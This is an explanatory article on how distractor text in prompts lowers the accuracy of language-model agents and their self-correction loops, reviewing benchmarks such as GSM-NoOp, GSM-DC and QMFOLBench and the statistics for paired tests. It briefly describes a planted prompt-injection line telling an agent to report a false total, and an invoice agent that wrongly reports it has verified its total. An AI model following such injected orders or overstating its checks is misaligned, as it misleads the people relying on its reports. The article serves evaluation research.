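# How distractors in the prompt affect the reasoning and self-correction of language-model agents

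## Agents, distractors and self-correction loops

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls tools, such as a file reader, a search engine or a command line, reads what they return, and uses it to choose its next step. The model receives all of this as one long text, the prompt, and much of it is usually irrelevant to the task. Irrelevant text can make the model's answers less accurate even when the prompt also contains everything needed for a correct answer. Many agents check and revise their own work, but they do so using much the same prompt, so the irrelevant text may affect the check too.

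A simple example is an agent asked to total this year's invoices from a folder. The folder contains three of them, for 40, 25 and 35, so the correct total is 100. It also contains an invoice for 60 that is clearly dated last year, and an agent that adds up every invoice in the folder reports 160.

### How the prompt grows

A large language model (LLM) can only write text, so to open a folder it must write a request for a tool call, which a program called the harness carries out. The harness also selects the text the model receives next. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Writers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) keep the two separate in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*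 treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. The second view is safer when reading published scores because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness starts with a list containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's request. It sends the list to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model sends a final message. In the invoice example, one call lists the folder and four more open the files, so the prompt contains the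 request, five calls and five results by the time the model adds anything up. The transcript is the text of the task so far that the harness shows the model, including the model's own actions and the tool results.

By default, everything stays in the transcript, for two practical reasons. First, the model keeps no memory between calls, so it can use a file it read ten steps ago only while the text is still in the prompt. Second, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which lets the provider reuse the computation already done on that part. Bolin explains that with this reuse, the computation needed to run the model over a conversation grows linearly instead of quadratically. Editing an early item would break the match. For this reason, when the working directory changes in the middle of a task, the Codex harness adds a new message and leaves the old one in place, so the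 prompt names two directories, one of them out of date.

Harnesses do compact the transcript, replacing part of it with something shorter, when it gets too long. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks in every round whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold for compaction. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a separate model call summarises the oldest events from the middle of the transcript, and the summary replaces them. But these measures are triggered by length, largely regardless of relevance. The invoice task takes only a few hundred words, so it never comes near a threshold. A summary is also not necessarily cleaner than the text it replaces. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later, and a summary that kept "total: 160" but lost the invoice dates would leave the agent worse off.

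The transcript can also differ from the world state, meaning the files, database rows and other things the agent's actions have changed. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. If the invoice agent has entered 160 in a ledger, deleting 160 from the transcript leaves the ledger wrong. When the agent later reads the ledger, it gets the figure back as a tool result that doesn't show the agent entered it.

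Many current models are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the invoices, it might be "40 + 25 = 65, 65 + 35 = 100, 100 + 60 = 160". The model reads each line as it writes the next, so an early mistake can affect later steps, although reasoning models can also stop, check a step and go back, which is a kind of self-correction within a single answer. In the invoice example, every addition is correct, but the model should not have included the fourth invoice, which raised the total from 100 to 160, so rechecking the sums will not reveal the mistake.

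### What counts as a distractor

A distractor is text in the prompt that leaves the correct answer unchanged but may change the model's answer. Last year's invoice is a distractor whether the model ignores it or includes it in the total. If only text that changed the model's answer counted, no model could be called robust to distractors. An unopened invoice in the folder is not yet a distractor, because its contents are not in the prompt. It becomes one when a tool result adds those contents to the transcript.

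Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, set two conditions for the distractors they generated for NoisyBench, a benchmark that puts irrelevant material in front of questions. A distractor must not change the correct answer, and it must not contain that answer, since that would make the question easier. Some of their distractors are random documents or stretches of unrelated chat. Others are hard negatives, which are written to look relevant to the question but contain nothing that helps answer it. Last year's invoice, left in the folder by accident, has the same effect because it has the right layout and an amount in the right place.

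An agent can also get the total wrong for reasons other than distraction, and a test that counts those errors as distraction will measure the wrong thing. Information may be missing. If the invoice for 60 had no date and nothing else available to the agent showed which year it belonged to, an agent that reported either 160 or 100 would be guessing, and it would do better to ask. The input may also be wrong in a way the agent can't check. If the supplier typed 52 instead of 25 on an invoice and no other record exists, the agent will report 127, as a careful accountant would, and the fault lies with the input. But a cover note claiming that all four invoices are from this year, when their printed dates show otherwise, is a distractor, because the agent can tell from the dates that the note is false and the right total is still 100.

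Sheer length is harder to separate out, because adding a distractor always makes the prompt longer, and length does some harm by itself. Anthropic uses the name "context rot" for the decline in a model's recall as its prompt fills up. The standard control is neutral filler, contentless text of the same length as the distractor. *Back to the Question* (2026) applies the idea to models that read images: for every distracting picture there is a version with a solid black picture of identical dimensions in its place. The share of the damage due to content is then

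(loss with real distractors − loss with black images) ÷ loss with real distractors.

If real distractors lower accuracy by 10 points and black images lower it by 4, the distractors' content accounts for 60 per cent of the loss. On three of the study's benchmarks, the black images did substantially less harm than the real distractors.

Two experiments on text suggest that prompt length alone does not explain the harm distractors do. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a retrieval test in which models had to find the one right record among 300. The prompt was always roughly 20,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and only the make-up of the wrong records varied. Accuracy still changed, and every model did worse when all 300 records followed the same template but referred to different entities. The models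 included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed since, but the control is still valid. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant passages ranged from 1 to 300 tokens, and the drop in the score that the model gave the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens. That is two or three sentences, or about the length of an invoice.

Prompt injection is text that someone has planted to give the model orders, such as a line in a file telling the agent to report a total of zero. It too leaves the right answer at 100, so it would count as a distractor, loosely defined. It is worth keeping separate because it works by issuing an instruction, and the attacker behind it can adapt to defences. Nobody left last year's invoice there to cause harm, and it contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in documents would correctly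 let it through. Lee and colleagues stress that their distractors do damage without any adversarial intent.

A paired test applies the definition by running the same items with and without the distractor and comparing the results item by item. In the invoice example, one run has last year's file in the folder and the other doesn't, with everything else the same. If the added length might itself affect the answer, a third run replaces the file with neutral filler. The correct total is 100 in every run, so a change in the task can't explain a different answer. The difference might still be due to chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently, so a serious test repeats each run.

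### Produce, detect, repair

In a self-correction loop, a model produces an answer, checks it for errors and revises it, once or repeatedly. To revise, the model normally writes a new attempt with the old one and the criticism still in its context. Each of these three stages can fail separately. For example, an agent may notice that a total is wrong without knowing why, or it may be able to produce the right total but never detect that its first one was wrong.

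The second stage may produce an error signal, which is any indication that an attempt is wrong, whether from a test, a tool, a person or the model itself. The source of the signal matters a great deal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for loops in which the same model generates, criticises and revises, with no tools, answer key or human feedback. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, contrasts these loops with correction that draws on outside sources, including programs that execute code, proof assistants, search engines, people, stronger models and the correct answers themselves. The correct answers are available only in experiments, and an agent that improves after being told which of its answers were wrong has shown that it can repair errors but not that it can detect them. Intrinsic self-correction does not reliably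 improve reasoning, which Chen and colleagues count among the more consequential findings on long tasks.

The invoice agent shows one way this can happen. After it produces a total of 160, the harness asks it to check its work. It reopens the folder, reads the same four files, adds the same four amounts and gets 160 again. Because the totals agree, the agent reports that it has verified the result. This check would have caught an addition error or a skipped file. But the agent included last year's invoice both times, so the second total adds little evidence that the first was correct. Comparing the date on each invoice with the wording of the request would have caught the mistake.

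The check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the agent's first total was 100, which is correct. On rereading the folder, it finds a fourth invoice that shouldn't be counted, concludes that it overlooked one, and changes the total to 160. A loop improves accuracy overall only if it changes more wrong answers to right ones than right answers to wrong ones.

An external error signal can catch a mistake that an agent repeats when it checks its own work, provided that the distractor does not affect the signal too. Suppose an agent is asked to total this year's invoices from a supplier. It adds four invoices, including one from the wrong year, and gets 160. A test that compares this total with this year's entries in the supplier's own accounts would catch the error, but a script that adds up every file in the folder would also return 160 and pass it. Even a reliable test may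 not help much if it reports only that the total is wrong. The agent might add the same four numbers again, or suspect that one invoice does not belong and drop one at random, with a one in four chance of choosing correctly. If the test reported that the total includes an invoice from the wrong year, the agent would only have to find that invoice and remove it.

During the repair, the prompt contains last year's invoice twice, because the agent read the folder twice. It now also contains the wrong total of 160 and the statement that the agent has verified it. The wrong total is itself a distractor by the definition above, because it doesn't change the right answer of 100 but may change what the model writes next. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "contextual drag" for the tendency of a model to make similar errors when it retries a problem with a failed attempt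 in the prompt. They observed this even when the prompt explicitly marked the earlier attempt as wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use "self-conditioning" for the rise in a model's error rate in the later steps of a long task when its own earlier errors are in the transcript.

A failed attempt is a difficult distractor to handle, though, because part of it is usually useful. The agent's first try also contains three correct amounts and shows which files exist, and if the harness deleted the whole attempt, the agent would have to find all of that out again. If the harness keeps the attempt, the next round of the loop has the old distractor in the prompt at each of its three stages, along with a new one that the agent wrote.

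## Writing distractors that leave the answer unchanged

A tester has to choose distractor text that could mislead a model and show that it is irrelevant to the answer. A string of random characters clearly has no bearing on a sum, but few models are likely to be misled by it. Text that could mislead a model has to resemble the material the answer depends on. The closer the resemblance, the harder it is to show that the text is irrelevant, because a careful reader is more likely to use it too.

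### From random strings to contradictions

Random strings resemble the task least. In the invoice folder, an example is a file of garbled characters from a bad scan. If accuracy falls, the model is sensitive to clutter or length, but steady accuracy doesn't show whether it can pick out the right invoices.

Unrelated sentences are readable but about something other than the task. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), for example, describes tests that put a long chunk of Shakespeare's plays before a problem. This checks whether a model can find its task among other material, which agents with long transcripts must do constantly. It doesn't check whether the model can tell relevant figures from irrelevant ones, because the plays contain no figures that compete with those in the problem. Recent models lose little accuracy on average to task-irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), GPT-5.5's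 average moved by at most half a point, and GPT-5.4's by at most 0.6 points except with reasoning switched off, when it lost 2.1. Individual answers still flipped between right and wrong in both directions, which can't be seen from the averages.

Related facts share people or objects with the task but aren't needed for the calculation. For example, a note that the supplier moved to a new warehouse in March tests whether a shared topic is enough to cause errors. A note that the supplier has 60 employees is a harder test, because the model could add the 60. Writing both versions helps separate errors caused by the topic from errors caused by the number.

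Last year's invoice is a hard negative, a distractor that the model can exclude only by applying a condition in the request, in this case the year. Hard negatives are the best test of whether a model can judge relevance, but they also cause most of the disputes about whether a test item is fair.

The last kind of distractor is a statement that contradicts the right answer or a fact behind it, like the false cover note about the invoices' dates. An agent's own failed attempt can also be a distractor of this kind. These distractors test which of two conflicting sources the model follows. The item is valid only if the prompt contains the information needed to settle the conflict, such as the dates printed on the invoices. A model that follows the note may be good at identifying irrelevant text but too ready to accept an assertion.

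### GSM-IC: sentences from templates

GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), which dates from 2023, adds an irrelevant sentence to questions from GSM8K, a standard set of over 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. The added sentences come from templates with slots for a name and a number. This makes it possible to vary whether the sentence is on the question's topic, whether it mentions someone from the question, and whether its number is similar in size to the others.

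An item in this style might be: "Lena has 12 stamps and buys 5 more. Lena's father is 48 years old. How many stamps does Lena have?" The answer is 17, and the father's age doesn't change it on any sensible reading.

Adding one such sentence sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that the design is limited to one distractor per question and short chains of reasoning. They add that because the models answer in free text, someone has to read a solution to find the step that went wrong.

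*Cutting Through the Noise* reports a similar effect from adding irrelevant variables to word problems, with an average relative drop of about 26 per cent, so a model that had solved 80 of 100 problems would solve about 59. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that most evaluations of altered maths questions in general used older or smaller models, where the effects are large, and that the few newer models tested showed smaller declines.

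### GSM-NoOp and the dispute over it

A hard negative is a distractor that can look as though it belongs in the sum. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to get 5,000 questions. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but requires no operation. In their best-known item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

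All 25 models did worse with the added statements. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 per cent to 63.1, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7 to 77.4. The paper reports a drop of up to 65 per cent, for Phi-3-mini, which matches the gap between its scores of 83.7 on the original GSM8K and 18.0 on GSM-NoOp. The drop is 62.7 points when measured against the templated questions without the added statements. This comparison is better because the first also includes any harm from changing the names and numbers.

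Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the clause, to show the model exactly which steps it needed. Scores mostly stayed within their normal spread, though some weaker models improved considerably. They concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They based this conclusion partly on results that don't involve distractors, such as lower scores when only the numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, argue that the statistics behind those results are weak.

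However, the models may have had a reason to subtract the kiwis. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might assume that Oliver doesn't want the small ones. This explanation is more convincing for some items than others. In another item, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now but mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, and o1-preview was plainly wrong to take off 10 per cent and answer $261.90. A third item asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1-preview and o1-mini compared the cost of what was left after the donation and got $39. Their answer is understandable because the clause is phrased as a condition of the question.

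*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection. Since Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release GSM-NoOp, the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified the clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and judged only 117, or 12.4 per cent, to be truly irrelevant. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 truly irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

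The audit was clearly right to reject some clauses, such as one saying that a review had found three of a basketball player's 3-pointers to be 2-pointers, which changes the points total. But it also rejected a note that an item was on sale for €12 last month and another that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season. These resemble last year's invoice, and if the question asks about the present, they are the hard negatives a tester wants. The clauses that passed include a reasonably hard one, about a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the question, and an easy one, which said that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. The audit therefore probably removed some hard distractors along with the ambiguous ones.

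Another problem is that the auditor was a language model. A model that is prone to using irrelevant figures may label them as relevant for the same reason. The audit would then remove the items that cause distraction, and the effect would disappear whether or not those items were fair. Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, and the two auditors agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One kept 12 per cent of the clauses and the other 36 per cent. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which makes the result more reliable than 117 questions alone would, but both auditors could share the same weakness.

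Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, rebuilt the dataset with more human checking. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that didn't affect the calculation but was plausible enough to distract. A program filled in the names and numbers, and the researchers checked a random sample of the finished questions by hand. They also wrote two sets of control clauses, one that used the distractor's numbers in a purely descriptive remark and one that contained no digits. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when it reasoned step by step.

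| Model | Clause without digits | Descriptive clause with the same numbers | GSM-NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

The loss grows as the clause looks more like part of the problem. The numbers themselves can't have caused the jump in the last column, since they are the same as in the middle column. This is good evidence that GSM-NoOp measures more than the effect of longer questions or extra digits. It only partly answers the ambiguity objection, because a clause that a reader could fairly take as relevant would also do more harm than a descriptive one. The person choosing the clauses knew the intended answers, and the paper doesn't report giving the questions to people who didn't. The results are also limited to three models, all from 2024.

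The original scores probably reflect both real distraction and reasonable readings of badly worded items, in unknown proportions. Distractor clauses that pass a strict audit barely lower the accuracy of strong 2026 models on school arithmetic. This result doesn't show how those models would handle harder distractors that are indisputably irrelevant.

### GSM-DC: distractors off the path to the answer

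Yang and colleagues avoid the dispute by building each problem so that its distractors are irrelevant. Each problem in their dataset, GSM-DC, starts as a graph. Every node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the second is calculated from the first. The arrows never form a loop. The generator picks the path of calculations that leads to the answer and then adds distractor nodes. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never from a distractor to the path, so deleting a distractor or changing its value can't change the answer.

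The generator then turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. One of the published examples comes down to these facts:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets at Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets and Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Meat Markets.
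- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. The path is 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5 so that numbers stay small, which makes the answer 1. The Engineering Campus sentence is a distractor with no connection to the path. The number of Seafood Supermarkets is a subtler distractor, because it depends on every quantity on the path but isn't used to calculate any of them.

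These distractors are hard negatives because they use the same sentence patterns and kinds of names as the relevant facts. Mentioning seafood cannot change the number of Meat Markets, because the other sentences define that number completely. The proof applies to the graph, though, so the sentences still have to express the graph clearly. This makes the language stilted, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their templates limit how natural the problems can sound. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic puzzles, adding distractor rules that are logically disjoint from the chain the model has to follow. If the chain is "A implies B, B implies C", a disjoint rule would be "P implies Q".

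Because the correct path is known, a program can also grade each step. Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities already defined. Path accuracy doesn't depend on the arithmetic. It checks that the solution includes every required dependency and no extra quantities, so a model that calculates the seafood total fails even if it correctly leaves the total out of later steps. Answer accuracy checks only the final number. It is the most lenient of the three, partly because a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five.

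Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors on problems of two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 per cent. Both models are from 2025, and newer models' accuracy will be different. The study didn't test neutral filler for comparison, so some of the fall may also come from the longer prompts.

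They also report that distractors do more harm when a problem takes more reasoning steps. In their description, the error rate is roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones, so doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error by about 1.08 and 1.40 respectively. But the formula can't describe step accuracy over the whole range. Grok-3-Beta's error on five-step problems is already 57 per cent with one distractor, and an exponent of 0.49 would push it past 100 per cent with four. The measured rise from 57 to 81 per cent implies an exponent nearer 0.13, so it is safer to quote the accuracies than the exponents.

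#### Training on strong distractors

The same generator can produce training problems. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps and tested them on problems of up to 22 steps. The training sets differed in how many distractors they contained. For a two-step problem, "light" meant up to two distractors, "medium" meant three or four, and "hard" meant five or more. The table shows step accuracy in per cent.

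| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16–22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Light and medium distractors helped much less and lowered accuracy on clean problems. On longer distracting problems, they made the model less accurate than training with no distractors did. Adding a few mild distractors to the training data as a precaution could therefore lower accuracy, at least with a model this small.

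Yang and colleagues then added a search at test time. The model proposes several versions of its next step, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues only from the best ones. The scoring model was trained on solutions in which a program had marked the first mistake, and everything after it, as wrong. For the model trained on hard distractors, the search raised accuracy from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent on the longer problems and from 78.0 to 79.5 per cent on the shorter ones. The largest gain in any setting was 6.3 points. Even the best combination failed on about three out of four longer problems. The training and test problems came from the same generator, so the model may have learned to recognise irrelevant text only in this style of problem.

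### Validating the items

Most agent tasks don't come from a graph, so the tester needs another way to show that a distractor is irrelevant. The following procedure combines the checks above and is meant to avoid their weaknesses.

1. Recompute the answer with the distractor included. Write the solution as a short program and enter the inserted text as data along with everything else. For the invoices, the program adds every amount dated this year, and it returns 100 with or without last year's file. If the tester leaves the new text out of the data, the program will return the old answer whatever the text says, and the clause about the 3-pointers would pass.

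2. Have people solve both versions. Give the version with the distractor to one group and the version without it to another, and don't tell anyone which sentence is new. If only the second group agrees on the intended answer, ask the others how they reached theirs. Someone who explains that the small kiwis shouldn't count has found an ambiguity. Someone who says "oh, I missed the date" has been distracted, and the item can stay. This distinction matters because, as Yang and colleagues note, psychologists have found that distractors make people slower and less accurate too. Asking people to solve the problem is probably also more reliable than asking them to label a clause as relevant or irrelevant, given how poorly the two auditing models agreed.

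3. Remove distractors that help. Lee and colleagues excluded any distractor containing the answer, and the same should go for intermediate results and hints about the method. A note that two of this year's invoices come to 65 doesn't change the total, but it does part of the work. Make this decision by reading the text. If the tester instead deletes every item on which a model happened to do better with the distractor, chance improvements disappear from the results while chance failures remain, and the distractors look more harmful than they are.

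4. Reword ambiguous items before discarding them. Adding "count every kiwi, whatever its size" to both versions removes the doubt and keeps the comparison fair, though it also makes the distractor easier to ignore. Report how many items were rejected and why, because a selection that keeps 12 per cent of the clauses may be much easier than the full set.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reviewed by hand any templated question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This finds broken questions with little effort, but in a distractor test, the decision to drop an item should depend only on the version without the distractor. Dropping items because models fail them with the distractor present would remove the failures the test is meant to find.

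## Measuring how much accuracy a distractor costs

The accuracy lost to a distractor is the model's accuracy on a set of items without it, minus its accuracy on the same items with it. Chance and the added prompt length can also change the score, so a good test measures both effects.

### Running a paired test

Once the items have passed the validity checks, the test has six steps.

1. Choose items of medium difficulty. Run the clean versions several times and keep mainly the items that the model gets right often but not always. Don't reuse these runs as the baseline, because an item that got through the selection by luck will tend to do worse next time, with or without a distractor.

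2. Run the clean versions again, at least twice. The share of items whose result changes between identical runs is the noise floor.

3. Run the distracted versions the same number of times, with the same model, settings and harness. Alternate them with the clean runs. If the provider's service gets worse for an hour and all the distracted runs fall within that hour, the result will look like distraction.

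4. Run a third version with neutral filler in place of the distractor, at the same point in the prompt and with the same number of tokens.

5. Change the dose. For the invoice task, that could mean one, four and sixteen invoices from last year, each time with filler to match. A model may cope with one old invoice but not with sixteen.

6. Change the position. Put the old invoice before the relevant ones, among them and after them. If it always comes last, it also pushes the relevant invoices further from the point where the model starts its answer, and the test can't separate the two effects.

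The noise floor varies too much between tests to reuse a figure from another one. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of items changed at least once on plain reruns. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4 per cent, flipped between two identical runs, but warns that two runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3 per cent, but its consistency over repeated runs was 16.3 points lower. The gap for GPT-5.4 was 7.7 points.

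Rewording a prompt can change results much more than rerunning it. The noise floor audit also changed the surface form of its prompts without changing the task, and scores then varied with standard deviations of roughly 5 to 21 points. Adding a distractor changes the surface form too. If a tester compares the loss only with plain reruns, a large loss shows that the added text had an effect, but any added text might have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares a prompt change with both repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt and a neutral change. In a distractor test, the filler version serves as both the neutral change and the length control.

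Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, include only part of this control. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that someone had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option. When the sentence credited the choice to a subject expert, the models switched in 41.1 per cent of cases. When it credited another AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in only 1.3 per cent. They also tested a filler sentence and found that accuracy was about the same as with no added sentence. But they didn't report how often the models switched to the same wrong option after reading the filler, so, as they acknowledge, small rates have no measured noise floor. Chance could therefore explain all of the 1.3 per cent, though it is unlikely to explain the 41.1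 per cent.

#### Items that are too easy or too hard

A distractor can make an item harder without lowering the model's accuracy on it, either because the model always gets the item right by a wide margin or because it already gets it wrong every time. Suppose that a distractor halves the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one. Accuracy on an item that the model gets right 50 per cent of the time falls to 33 per cent, a loss of 17 points. The same distractor lowers accuracy from 98 per cent to only 96 on an easy item, and from 5 per cent to about 2.6 on a hard one. A test made up of very easy or very hard items would therefore need thousands of runs to detect the effect.

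*Reasoning Shift* included a check of this kind in its experiment that put Shakespeare in front of olympiad problems. The researchers ran each of 30 problems 50 times with the added text and 50 times without it, then grouped the problems by how often the model solved them without the added text. Most of the accuracy loss was on the medium and hard problems.

Another limitation of multiple-choice items is that a model guessing at random will still get some answers right, about a third when there are three options.

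Choosing items of medium difficulty makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the measured loss of accuracy larger than it would be on a typical mix of work. An agent whose real tasks are mostly easy for it will lose fewer points in use than in the test. To predict accuracy in use, a tester also needs a random sample of real tasks.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester runs each of 200 items twice, once without a distractor and once with one, and sorts the items by their two results.

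| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 73 per cent, a loss of 7 points. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 34 items whose result changed. The other 166 say nothing about which version is harder. If the distractor had no effect, each changed item would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 17 of each. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

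(24 − 10)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 196 ÷ 34 = 5.76.

If the distractor had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 5.76 or higher about 1.6 per cent of the time. The distractor therefore probably lowered accuracy.

A common correction, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), makes the test slightly stricter by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which here gives 169 ÷ 34 = 4.97. Another slightly stricter version calculates the exact probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10, which is 2.4 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 items have changed, because the approximation is less reliable with small numbers.

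The loss is statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 12.6 points, so the distractor's effect could be minor or serious. Pairing, which means testing the same items in both versions, made the estimate more precise. If the tester had used 200 items for the clean version and a different 200 for the distracted one, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more about one time in ten.

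Some of the 34 changes would probably have happened without the distractor. Suppose that two clean runs disagree on 12 items, 6 in each direction. Chance changes like these roughly cancel out, so they make the net loss of 14 items less certain but don't bias it. They do bias any figure that counts changes in only one direction. For example, *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) defines a "distraction rate" as the share of right answers that become wrong when the prompt contains irrelevant text. In the invented test, 24 of the 160 right answers became wrong, or 15 per cent, but nearly 4 per cent would have become wrong on a rerun without the distractor.

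If the tester runs every version of 200 items three times, the tester should still count 200 items, not 600, because answers to the same item tend to be alike. For each item, the tester subtracts the share of right answers in the distracted runs from the share in the clean runs. A permutation test then reverses the sign of each difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *evalci* includes this test too.

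#### Separating length from content

The tester now replaces each distractor with neutral filler, and the model gets 154 items right, compared with 160 without any added text and 146 with the distractors. Of the 14 lost answers, 6 (160 − 154) are therefore attributable to the added length and 8 (154 − 146), or 57 per cent, to the distractors' content.

This split is much less certain than the total. The 8-item gap between filler and distractor needs a separate McNemar test, and it passes the 3.84 threshold only if results changed on no more than 16 items between those two versions. The number was probably higher, since results changed on 34 items between the clean and distracted versions. If results also change on 17 per cent of items between filler and distractor, the tester would need about 830 items for a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of this size. A test can therefore be large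 enough to show that a distractor does harm but too small to show how much of the harm comes from its content.

### Losses on logic puzzles in 2026 models

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces QMFOLBench, a benchmark that varies the number of distractors while keeping the underlying logic the same. Each task gives the model a set of rules, for example that every student who has passed an exam and taken a certain course can graduate. The model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. There are 2,880 tasks, with 576 each at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 distractor rules.

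The distractors share terms with the real rules, so they are hard negatives. A program makes some by copying a rule and replacing one of its terms with a new one, for instance "passed the exam and joined the chess club" in place of "passed the exam and taken the course". It makes the others by linking a term from the real rules to new ones. A language model then writes the rules in English and translates them back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that they still give the intended answer. The researchers also inspected 50 tasks by hand and found no inconsistencies.

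| Model | Accuracy with no distractors (%) | Accuracy with 20 (%) | Wrong answers out of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 | 2 → 7 |
| GPT-5.4, high thinking effort | 98.1 | 96.4 | 11 → 21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.8 | 16 → 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.4 | 89.8 | 44 → 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 87.7 | 66.1 | 71 → 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 81 → 135 |
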